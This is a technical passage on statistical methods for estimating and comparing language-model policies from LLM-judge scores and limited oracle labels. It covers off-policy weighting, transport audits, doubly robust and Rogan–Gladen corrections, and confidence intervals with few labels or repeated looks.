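| Estimate of B's value | Average of m(W) + (R / e(W)) × (Y − m(W)) | Average of q_B + (p_B / p_A) × (Y − q) |
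| What it needs | Access to B, and oracle labels on some of B's responses | Labels on A's responses, and the probability of each under both policies |
| Positivity | Every kind of response from B can get a label | A could have given any response that B might give |

Response probabilities are much harder to work with when the response is free text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If B makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than A does, the response gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

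### Fresh responses or logged ones

The 2026 version of Landesberg and Narayan's paper compares the two approaches on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary prompt. There were four other policies. Two were a clone of the base policy with a different random seed and a "premium" policy using the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The other two were the base model with a prompt about choosing between parallel universes and a policy with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The oracle was GPT-5, and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much. The surrogate predictor was trained only on oracle labels for the base policy's responses. The *direct* estimate is the plug-in estimate from a policy's fresh responses.

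Landesberg and Narayan varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the labelled share from 5% to 100%, with 50 random draws of each combination. These are the averages over all settings.

| Estimator | Responses used | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge average | Fresh | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Direct | Fresh | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Direct, with response length | Fresh | 94.4% | 89.5% |
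| Importance weighting | Logged | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| Importance weighting, stabilised | Logged | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Both | 78.3% | 46.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised, with length | Both | 94.1% | 87.7% |

Importance weighting did no better than guessing, which would put half of the pairs in the right order and find the best of the five policies 20% of the time. The direct estimate did best, but its lead over the raw judge average is small and comes mostly from adding response length as a feature. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy, which should be easy to place last. If both methods got those four right, the direct estimate ordered about 91% of the other pairs correctly and the raw average about 85%.

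Landesberg and Narayan expected importance weighting to work once they had dealt with its extreme weights. The raw weights ranged from about 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10², which reduced the effective sample size to less than 1% of the prompts for three of the policies. Replacing the weights with a smooth function of the judge's score raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the ranking stayed poor.

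Their explanation is that the base policy rarely gives the kinds of response that the other policies typically give. They defined a region containing 90% of a target policy's responses and measured how many of the base policy's responses fell in it. The share was 80% for the clone, 49% for the parallel-universe prompt, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the premium one. They also derived a lower bound on the standard error of importance weighting:

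standard error ≥ σ × (α / √(β × n)) × √(1 + χ²).

Here n is the number of logged responses, α and β are the shares of the target policy's and the base policy's responses that fall in the region, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label there, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within it. They recommend against relying on logged responses when β is below 0.70.

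By this formula, though, most of the loss comes from the mismatch within the region, and only a small part from a low β. For the premium policy, α/√β is 0.9/√0.19, or 2.1, while the whole bound is 24 times what it would be with perfect overlap. The parallel-universe prompt has a much higher β, but its bound is 61 times what it would be with perfect overlap.

Estimates made with the stabilised weights also contain little information about which policy is better. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights typically differ from 1 by only about 22%, so the estimate for every policy is close to the base policy's own average.

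The response probabilities were unreliable too. The clone has the same model and prompt as the base policy, so all its weights should be 1, but its raw effective sample size was 26% instead of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't fully separate this problem from the lack of overlap. But in their simulation with exact probabilities, β fell from over 0.8 with 25 tokens to under 0.01 with 400 for the two larger of three policy changes, and the error of importance weighting grew by a factor of 20 to 50. The direct estimate's error stayed at about 0.01.

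The doubly robust estimate did well because it used fresh responses and was nearly the same as the direct estimate. Its correction used the difference between the predictions of two versions of the surrogate predictor, one trained on all the labels and one trained without the response's fold. This difference is usually small. The correction didn't use the logged responses' oracle labels, so the benchmark is a weak test of doubly robust off-policy estimation with real labels in the correction.

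For most evaluations of language models, collecting fresh responses is cheap and avoids all these problems. The current version of *CJE*, Landesberg and Narayan's software, has no off-policy estimators, though they are available in an older release. Logged responses are still useful when the oracle label is an outcome, such as whether the customer came back, because a fresh response has no outcome until a customer sees it.

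### Transport

The direct estimate has a weakness of its own, which is that it borrows A's predictor. If the company has no labels on B's responses, the error from using m is

V_B − (average of m over B's responses) = average of Y − m(W) over B's responses.

The right-hand side is B's average residual. If it is zero, the predictor *transports* from A to B.

Suppose policy B writes longer and more confident answers, and the judge passes 75% of them, compared with 60% for A. Using A's acceptance rates, 0.9 after a pass and 0.3 after a fail, the company estimates B's value as 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. But the judge overrates confident answers, and the accountant would accept only 80% of B's passing answers. B's true value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675, and its average residual is −0.075. The company would think the new prompt improved the assistant by 9 points, when the real gain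 was 1.5.

Scoring more of B's responses wouldn't help, and neither would labeling more of A's. Landesberg and Narayan point out that the questions can be exactly the same for both policies. The policies give different kinds of responses, and that changes what the judge's score means.

Transport is a weaker condition than having the right predictor. If the accountant accepted 80% of B's passed responses and 60% of its failed ones, both of A's rates would be wrong for B, but the errors would cancel and the estimate would be correct. The errors might not cancel within a subset of the questions, so a predictor that transports overall can still be biased for questions about inheritance tax, for example.

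### What an audit can detect

To check transport, Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting oracle labels for a random sample of 50 to 200 of B's responses. The evaluator calculates the residuals and applies a t-test:

t = average residual / (standard deviation of the residuals / √n).

With a single policy, a t beyond about ±2 is evidence of bias. An evaluator who tests several policies should use a stricter threshold. The standard error should also include the uncertainty in m, because m is estimated from a limited number of labels.

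An audit of this size detects only large biases. The second and fourth columns of the table give the smallest bias that the test would detect 80% of the time. In the example, B's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.42. The last column uses 0.19, which is roughly the value implied by a sample audit of graded scores in Landesberg and Narayan's software documentation.

| Labels on B | Smallest bias, accept-or-reject labels | Chance of catching the bias of −0.075 | Smallest bias, graded scores |
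|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.165 | 25% | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 44% | 0.053 |
| 200 | 0.083 | 72% | 0.038 |

With 100 labels, the audit would more than half the time pass a predictor that makes a 1.5-point gain look like a 9-point gain. A pass means only that the data are compatible with zero bias, as well as with many other values. In the sample audit, the software reported a pass based on 48 labels with an average residual of +0.007. The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to +0.06, so the predictor could have been off by 5 points in either direction.

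To show that the bias is small, the company would have to choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. For a tolerance of 3 points, this takes about 740 accept-or-reject labels, even if the average residual is exactly zero. Recent versions of *CJE* can report an audit as inconclusive, and they mark a borrowed predictor as unchecked if no one has audited it.

The audit labels are more useful for correcting the borrowed estimate than for a pass-or-fail test. Because they are a random sample of oracle labels on B's responses, the company can add B's average residual to the borrowed estimate, which gives the ordinary doubly robust estimate for B. This estimate is unbiased whether or not m transports, and it doesn't need cross-fitting, because m was not trained on B's labels. With 100 labels, its standard error is about 0.042. Landesberg and Narayan mention this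 correction but by default prefer to withhold the policy's value and retrain the predictor, because the correction fixes only the average. However, a policy value requires only the average, and the main benefit of retraining is a smaller standard error.

### When borrowing fails

In the chat benchmark, the predictor passed the audit for the clone, the premium policy and the parallel-universe prompt. It failed for the unhelpful policy, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judge had scored misleading answers far too high. Landesberg and Narayan still accept that this policy ranks last, but not its estimated value.

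Landesberg and Narayan also ran a test on 257 programming problems, with unit tests as the oracle and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The base policy was GPT-4o, whose code passed the unit tests 87.4% of the time. Two of the other four policies failed the audit. One of these used GPT-4o mini, and they attribute its failure to the model judging its own code.

The pass rates suggest another explanation. The judge could barely tell working code from broken code, and a predictor based on a useless judge gives every response the base policy's average. The last column shows the average residual such a predictor would have.

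| Policy | True pass rate | Audit | Average residual | With a useless judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | Passed | | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | Passed | | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | Failed | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | Failed | −0.280 | −0.314 |

The predictor passed for the two policies that were as good as the base policy and failed for the two that were worse. GPT-4o mini may favour its own code, but such a bias isn't needed to explain the results.

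This is part of a general problem with borrowed predictors. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 and the judge makes its two kinds of error at the same rates on both policies. Then

borrowed estimate for B = V_A + R² × (V_B − V_A),

where R² is the share of the label's variance that m explains on policy A. The formula holds because m is higher on average for good responses than for bad ones, and the difference is exactly R². In the running example it is 0.79 − 0.41, or 0.385 before rounding. If B's true value is 0.90, the borrowed estimate is 0.66 + 0.385 × 0.24 = 0.75. A real gain of 24 points shrinks to 9, while the judge's raw pass rate would have risen by 15. The order of the two policies is still right, which helps to explain how a borrowed predictor can rank policies well and get their values wrong.

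### Shifts in the share of good responses

The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this shrinkage because it uses the judge's error rates instead of the accountant's acceptance rates for passed and failed responses. If the error rates stay the same, it gives 0.90 for policy B. It also helps when the labelled set has an unusual share of good responses. Suppose the company's only labels come from an old set in which 30% of the responses were good. The accountant would have accepted about 67% of the passed responses and 9% of the failed ones. Those rates give an estimate of 0.43 for policy A, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.66.

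Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 9,999 pairwise comparisons of answers from Chatbot Arena. People preferred the first answer in about 51% of the test comparisons, while that share varied from 30% to 70% in the labelled set. The bias of the calibrated scores was proportional to the mismatch between the two shares and ranged from −0.14 to +0.14, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007 in absolute value. When the shares matched, the calibrated scores were more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

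But Rogan–Gladen requires error rates that are the same for every policy, and in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen they weren't. On biology questions, the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge passed was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Rogan–Gladen divides by this difference, so using one model's error rates for the other greatly magnifies any mismatch, and the biology comparison with shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. On maths questions the two differences were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the 95% interval for the gap between them just included zero. Fiedler warns that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

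If two policies differ in value and the judge is imperfect, its error rates and its acceptance rates can't both be the same for the two policies. So at least one of the two ways of borrowing relies on a false assumption, and only labels on B can show which.

### What sharing labels saves

Landesberg and Narayan claim that labelling everything costs 14 times as much as sharing one predictor across their five policies, and that the shared predictor puts 99% of pairs in the right order. At their prices, labelling all 25,000 responses costs $55. Labelling 5% of the base policy's responses costs $0.55 and judging all 25,000 responses costs $3.50, for a total of $4.05. With only the base policy, labelling everything costs 8.8 times as much as using the predictor.

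The 99% comes from the setting with about 5,000 prompts, 5% of them labeled; the average over all settings is 94%. The cost excludes audits, which Landesberg and Narayan expect to add 10–20% at first. At their prices, auditing the other four policies with 50 to 200 labels each would add $0.44 to $1.76, or 11–43%, and reduce the saving to a factor of 9 to 12. At 100 labels each, the audits would need 400 labels, more than the roughly 250 used to train the predictor.

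The comparison with labelling everything also favours the surrogate, since few evaluators would label everything. The same $4.05 would buy about 370 labels for each policy, enough to estimate its mean reasonably precisely from labels alone, without relying on transport.

The documentation for *CJE* recommends labelling a random sample from each policy when there are only a few, with at least 20 labels per policy. Sharing one predictor becomes more attractive as the number of policies grows. The company can train it on labels from all the policies and still correct each policy's estimate with that policy's residuals, provided it cross-fits the predictor.

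### Raters and outputs that differ from deployment

Sometimes the labels come from the right policy but the wrong mix of raters or outputs. Paid online raters tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, for example, and some of them skip disturbing content. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for both problems at once. They average a surrogate predictor over the outputs and raters expected at deployment, then add the residuals from the ratings they have, each with the weight

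(share at deployment / share in the rated sample) / (chance that the rater completes the rating).

If older people make up 40% of the users but 20% of the raters, and complete 80% of their ratings, each rating they complete gets a weight of (40/20)/0.8 = 2.5.

With free text, the evaluator has to estimate these weights, and dividing one fitted model by another is noisy. Guerdan and colleagues therefore fit the weight directly, as a function w of the rater's and the output's features. They choose the w that minimises

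(average of C × w² over the rated sample) − 2 × (average of w over the deployment sample),

where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. For each kind of rater and output, this is smallest when w equals the weight above.

The predictor's inputs include *persona ratings*, which a language model gives when told to rate as a person of a certain age, sex or background would. Using weights to apply one population's labels to another requires, here as elsewhere, that the average rating for a given kind of rater and content be the same in both populations.

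The team tested the method on data for which they knew the right answer. They used 1,000 conversations from the PRISM dataset, with GPT-5's helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100 in place of human ones. They also used 300 conversations from the DICES dataset, with human ratings of harm from 1 to 4. They varied the mix of raters and conversations and removed some ratings, more often for some items than others. They made most of the persona ratings by adding errors to the true ones. The table averages over these conditions.

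| Method | PRISM, average error | PRISM, coverage of 95% intervals | DICES, average error | DICES, coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| PPI with a recalibrated predictor | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

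PPI++ failed because it assumes that the ratings are a random sample of the target population. The doubly robust method with directly fitted weights did best, but its 86% is still well short of 95%. How the team estimated the weights mattered as much as the doubly robust formula, since the version with two separate models did worse than recalibrated PPI on DICES.

The best method's intervals were valid on both datasets once the persona ratings' correlation with the true ratings reached 0.65. Real language models had lower correlations on DICES, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. Even so, with every model the team tried, the doubly robust intervals contained the true value much more often than the recalibrated PPI intervals did.

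## Confidence intervals when labels are few

So far, most of the standard errors for the tax assistant have used its true acceptance rates. In practice the company doesn't know those rates, so it must estimate the standard error from the same labels it uses to estimate the policy value. That works well with 500 labels, but the usual methods can be very inaccurate with 30.

### The standard interval

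The calculation uses each item's value of the efficient influence function, φ.

1. For each of the N items, labelled or not, compute φ = m(W) + (R / e(W)) × (Y − m(W)) − estimate, using a predictor trained without that item's label.
2. Take the standard deviation of the N values.
3. Divide it by √N to get the standard error.

In the running example, the standard deviation of φ is 1.69, so the standard error is 1.69/100, or about 0.017. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate of 0.66, from 0.627 to 0.693.

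### Responses that share a prompt

Step 3 assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 10,000 responses are really four answers to each of 2,500 questions. A hard question tends to produce four bad answers, so the data contain less information than 10,000 separate questions would. To allow for this, the company adds up the influence values within each question before squaring them:

standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ over questions of (sum of φ for that question)² ).

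The effect of correlation between answers to the same question depends on how the company draws the labels. Suppose the predictions for two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, and so do the residuals. If the company draws each response separately, it rarely labels two answers to one question, and the standard error rises only from 0.017 to 0.018. If it picks 125 questions and labels all four answers to each, the standard error is 0.027. The simple formula would still give about 0.017, and its 95% intervals would contain the true value only 79% of the time.

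The correlation can be even higher. In Landesberg's test of choosing between answers to the same prompt, 81% of the variance in the oracle labels was between prompts and 19% between answers to one prompt.

The same correlation helps when the company compares two policies. If both answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both estimates, and part of the error cancels in the difference. The company should therefore subtract one policy's influence value from the other's for each question and use the standard deviation of these differences. The results below assume the same correlations of 0.5 and 500 labels per policy.

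| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each policy | 0.024 |
| Same questions, labels drawn separately | 0.023 |
| Same questions, both answers labelled | 0.017 |

Nearly all the noise comes from the labelled residuals, so sharing questions helps little unless the accountant also rates both answers to the same question.

Comparing the two policies' separate intervals by eye would lose this gain. Suppose the estimates are 0.66 and 0.70, each with a standard error of 0.017. Their intervals, 0.63 to 0.69 and 0.67 to 0.73, overlap. But when both answers are labelled, the interval for the difference is 0.007 to 0.073, which excludes zero.

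### The predictor is also an estimate

The standard interval accounts for noise in the labels through the weighted residuals. An analyst who reports the plug-in estimate and treats the predictor as known leaves out most of that noise. For the tax assistant, the calculated standard error would be 0.003, but the real one is 0.017 because the acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3 are estimated from 500 labels. The nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 27% of the time.

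Landesberg and Narayan measured this problem on their chat benchmark, leaving out the deliberately unhelpful policy. They used samples of 250 to 2,500 prompts, labelled 5% or 25% of each sample, and compared three kinds of nominal 95% interval.

The first treated the predictor as fixed. It contained the true value in 15% to 52% of cases, depending on the setting.

The second added a *jackknife* estimate of the predictor's contribution. The analyst leaves out one fold of labels at a time, refits the predictor and records the new plug-in estimate. With K folds, the added variance is

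((K − 1)/K) × Σ (estimate without fold k − average of these estimates)².

This raised coverage to between 70% and 89%.

The third was a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the study. The analyst draws prompts at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original study, then refits the predictor and recomputes the estimate. The analyst repeats this 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. A prompt can be drawn more than once, and all its copies have to stay in the same fold, or the predictor would train on the labels it is supposed to predict. Coverage was between 93% and 99%, and 500 repeats did about as well as 2,000.

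The third method also added the average held-out residual to the plug-in estimate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bootstrap or this correction caused the improvement. Some of Landesberg and Narayan's other results provide a little evidence on this. They divided each estimate's error by its calculated standard error. For a good method, these scaled errors should average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.

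| Method | Prompts labelled | Coverage | Average scaled error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor treated as fixed | 5% | 22% | 1.52 | 9.01 |
| Jackknife | 5% | 80% | 0.48 | 3.11 |
| Bootstrap with correction | 5% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Predictor treated as fixed | 50% | 56% | −0.07 | 2.63 |
| Jackknife | 50% | 87% | −0.05 | 1.96 |
| Bootstrap with correction | 50% | 97% | 0.11 | 0.92 |

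With half of the prompts labelled, the jackknife's average error was almost zero, but its coverage was only 87% because its standard errors were too small. One likely reason is that the jackknife estimates a variance from very few numbers. With five folds, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, and using 1.96 instead would give about 88% coverage even if the estimate were unbiased and normally distributed. Landesberg and Narayan also note that the theory behind the jackknife is shaky for isotonic regression, whose steps can jump when a few labels change.

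Bias probably contributed as well, at least at 5%, where the jackknife's coverage fell from 89% with 500 prompts to 70% with 2,500. Coverage would fall in this way if the bias stayed the same while the standard error shrank. The averages could hide such a bias because they combine three policies, and a positive bias for one could cancel a negative bias for another.

The missing comparison is the corrected estimate with the standard interval and no bootstrap. In the simulations by Lee and Kim and by Chen and colleagues, that combination's coverage was at most about four percentage points below nominal, even with 50 labels or fewer. The correction therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in coverage, and the bootstrap might add a few points when labels are scarce.

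### A few dozen labels

The standard interval requires that the estimate be roughly normally distributed and the calculated standard error be roughly right. Both become doubtful with few labels. For the tax assistant, the calculated standard error is typically off by about 4% with 500 labels, 12% with 50 and 18% with 20. Using a multiplier from the t distribution instead of 1.96 compensates for some of this error.

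High acceptance rates cause more trouble. Suppose the assistant has improved to a true value of 0.95, and the accountant reads 30 randomly chosen responses. The chance that they accept all 30 is 21%. The labelled mean is then 1 and its calculated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only the value 1, which is wrong. Over all possible samples, the usual interval contains the true value only 78% of the time. The bootstrap can't fix the case where all 30 are accepted, because every resample also contains only acceptances.

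The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by computing the standard error from each candidate value instead of from the data. It contains every v for which

|labelled mean − v| ≤ 1.96 × √(v(1 − v)/n).

After 30 acceptances out of 30, it runs from 0.89 to 1. Its coverage in this example is 94%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared about ten or more methods for each of several tasks, using samples of 15 to 100 items. The data were pass-or-fail verdicts, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. They came from real benchmark results and from simulated distributions, including awkward ones with many zeros. Arawjo ran 2,000 simulated studies per setting for single averages and 300 for paired differences.

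The Wilson interval did best for a single pass rate. For the difference between two pass rates on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the counts slightly before applying the usual formula. For averages of graded scores, Arawjo recommends a t interval on a logistic scale. Bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow, and with paired pass-or-fail data none of them reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. One smoothed version reached 95% coverage for graded scores but became too wide as the sample grew. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

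This conflicts with Landesberg and Narayan's advice to always use the bootstrap. Their intervals had 93% coverage even in their smallest setting, with only about 12 labelled prompts. The results may differ because their oracle gave graded scores, which rarely all come out the same, and because they refitted the predictor on every resample. A resample contains fewer distinct labelled prompts than the original data, so the refitted predictors are noisier, which widens the interval. An ordinary bootstrap of an average lacks this widening, and with 15 labels its interval is about 12% narrower than a t interval. For accept-or-reject labels, Arawjo's results are the better guide. For graded scores with a fitted predictor, the refitting bootstrap is a reasonable choice, though the evidence for it comes from a single benchmark.

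Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, also does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Even with 15 labels, though, an accountant reading responses from an assistant with a true value of 0.95 accepts all of them 46% of the time.

When an outcome is rare, the standard confidence interval can be too narrow even with a large sample. In the earlier example of harmful tax advice, the labeled sample of unflagged responses would usually include no harmful ones, and the standard interval would then run from about 0.005 to 0.007. Allowing for the harm that those labels could have missed raises the upper limit to about 0.012. The company can calculate such a limit separately for any group in which all the labels agree.

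Large weights cause the same kind of failure. A useful check is the share of the total squared influence that comes from the five largest values. If it is more than half, the effective number of observations behind the standard error is tiny, and neither the normal formula nor the bootstrap is reliable. But a low share doesn't prove the interval is sound, because the problem items may be missing from the sample.

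### Tests of corrected comparisons

Arawjo also checked whether comparisons between policies stay reliable after a PPI correction. He adapted nine standard tests, such as the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, and ran each on 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference. The scenarios varied in judge bias, noise level and number of labels, and each was simulated 200 times. The corrected tests reported a difference about 5% of the time, as they should. Tests on raw judge scores often had much higher false positive rates.

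Uncorrected tests can produce more false positives when the judge agrees more closely with people. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when a common measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a more consistent judge has less noise to mask its bias, so it produces narrow intervals around the wrong value.

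The corrected tests assume random labelling, and their false-positive rates got worse when Arawjo broke that assumption. The study also changed how PPI++ chooses its multiplier λ. *Evalstats* bootstraps the labels to estimate the uncertainty in λ, and relies less on λ when that uncertainty is large.

Fiedler simulated a different risk, that of reusing one model's labels to correct another model's score. The two models' true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, the judge's quality, defined as the share of right answers it passed minus the share of wrong answers it passed, varied but was always 0.05 higher on one model than on the other. PPI++ used labels for both models, and its 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout. With the Rogan–Gladen correction using shared error rates, coverage was too low even for moderately good judges.

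In the other set, the judge's quality was 0.3 on model A and between 0.3 and 0.6 on model B. At 0.6, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the judge's raw verdicts. For example, suppose B's true accuracy is 0.70 and the judge correctly classifies 80% of B's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The judge then passes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of B's answers. If the judge classifies only 65% of each kind correctly on model A, correcting B's pass rate with A's error rates gives (0.62 − 0.35)/0.30 = 0.90. If A's true accuracy is 0.65, the 5-point gap between the models is estimated as 25 points, and more data would only narrow the interval around 25.

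### Repeated looks

A 95% interval is valid for a single look planned in advance. A company that pays for each label will be tempted instead to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer looks clear. With five equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14%, and with 20 looks it is about 25%. If the company keeps labelling until an interval excludes its target of, say, 0.66, it will eventually find one even if the true value is 0.66.

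One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and widen every interval, as researchers often do in clinical trials. Another is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however many looks there are. The company can then stop at any time, for any reason. The table shows how much wider the intervals become for the tax assistant with 500 labels.

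| Plan | Standard errors on each side | Interval around 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 1.96 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Five equally spaced looks | 2.41 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Unlimited looks | about 3.0 | 0.61 to 0.71 |

The last row uses a standard construction for normal data with a known variance, tuned to be narrowest at 500 labels. The interval is about 55% wider than one for a single look, so matching the single-look width would take about 2.4 times as many labels. The multiplier also grows with the amount of data, but only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that amount.

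*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* builds confidence sequences that don't need the normal approximation. The underlying idea is a bet. For each candidate value v, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the sign of the next item's score,

m(W) + (R / e(W)) × (Y − m(W)) − v.

If v is the true value, the score averages zero whatever has happened so far, so no strategy can make money on average. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence contains every v for which the gambler hasn't yet reached $20. The bets must never put the gambler into debt, so propensities need a minimum that limits how large a score can be.

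The same argument holds when labelling adapts to earlier labels. If the first 100 labels show that the judge is unreliable on inheritance tax, the company can raise the propensity for those questions from then on. The score still averages zero at the true value, provided the company sets each propensity before drawing the label and trains the predictor only on earlier items. Training this way makes the folds of cross-fitting unnecessary.

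The paper's method collects its first 30 labels by uniform sampling, then learns both the predictor and the propensities as it goes. On Chatbot Arena data, it needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing anytime-valid method. But if the evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance and each label is between 0 and 1, a plain average needs at most about 385 random labels to give a 95% interval of that width. Being able to stop at any time therefore required more extra labels than the judge and the adaptive labelling saved.

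An evaluator who wants adaptive labelling but can commit to a stopping point can avoid this drawback. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study platforms that choose which two models to compare next based on earlier votes. They weight each vote by one over the probability of choosing that pair, add predictions from a judge, and prove that intervals based on the normal distribution are valid in large samples when the stopping time is set in advance. Without the weights, pairs that the platform shows often count for too much, and the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited votes if the model that turns votes into scores doesn't fit perfectly. They also prove that the platform has to keep some randomness in its choices when the judge is imperfect.

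### The value of the winner

Suppose the company tests five prompts that all have a true value of 0.66 and reports the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high on average, because choosing the highest favors prompts with positive errors. The table assumes independent errors with a standard error of 0.017.

| Policies compared | Average overestimate for the winner | Coverage of its usual 95% interval |
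|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.020 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.032 | 60% |

Each policy's estimate is unbiased before the company chooses, but the winner's estimate tends to be too high. Using the same questions and labels for every policy reduces this overestimate, because shared errors don't affect which policy wins. With five policies, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers it from 0.020 to 0.014. The overestimate is also smaller when one policy is clearly better than the rest, since that policy would win anyway.

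Choosing the policy with the highest estimate is still sensible. The only problem is reporting its value, or its lead over the others, as if the company had picked it beforehand.

The company can widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to be right at once. With five policies, 2.58 standard errors on each side give at least a 95% chance that every interval, including the winner's, contains its true value. More comparisons require wider intervals. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs. The simplest corrections need about four standard errors on each side to cover all 780 differences at once. Methods that use the correlation between comparisons are less conservative for testing which differences are real.

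Rankings have the same problem, and simultaneous intervals can show how uncertain a ranking is. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Landesberg and Narayan recommend limiting the expected share of false discoveries when an evaluator compares more than five policies. This makes claimed differences between policies more trustworthy, but it doesn't correct the winner's estimated value. Landesberg and Narayan leave inference after selection to future work.

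The simplest solution is to estimate the winner's value again from fresh labels on new questions. Luck in the first round doesn't affect the second, so the standard interval is valid. For the tax company, the simultaneous interval for the best of five prompts would extend 0.044 on each side of the estimate. Another 500 labels on the winner alone would reduce this to 0.033, adding a fifth to the 2,500 labels used to choose it.
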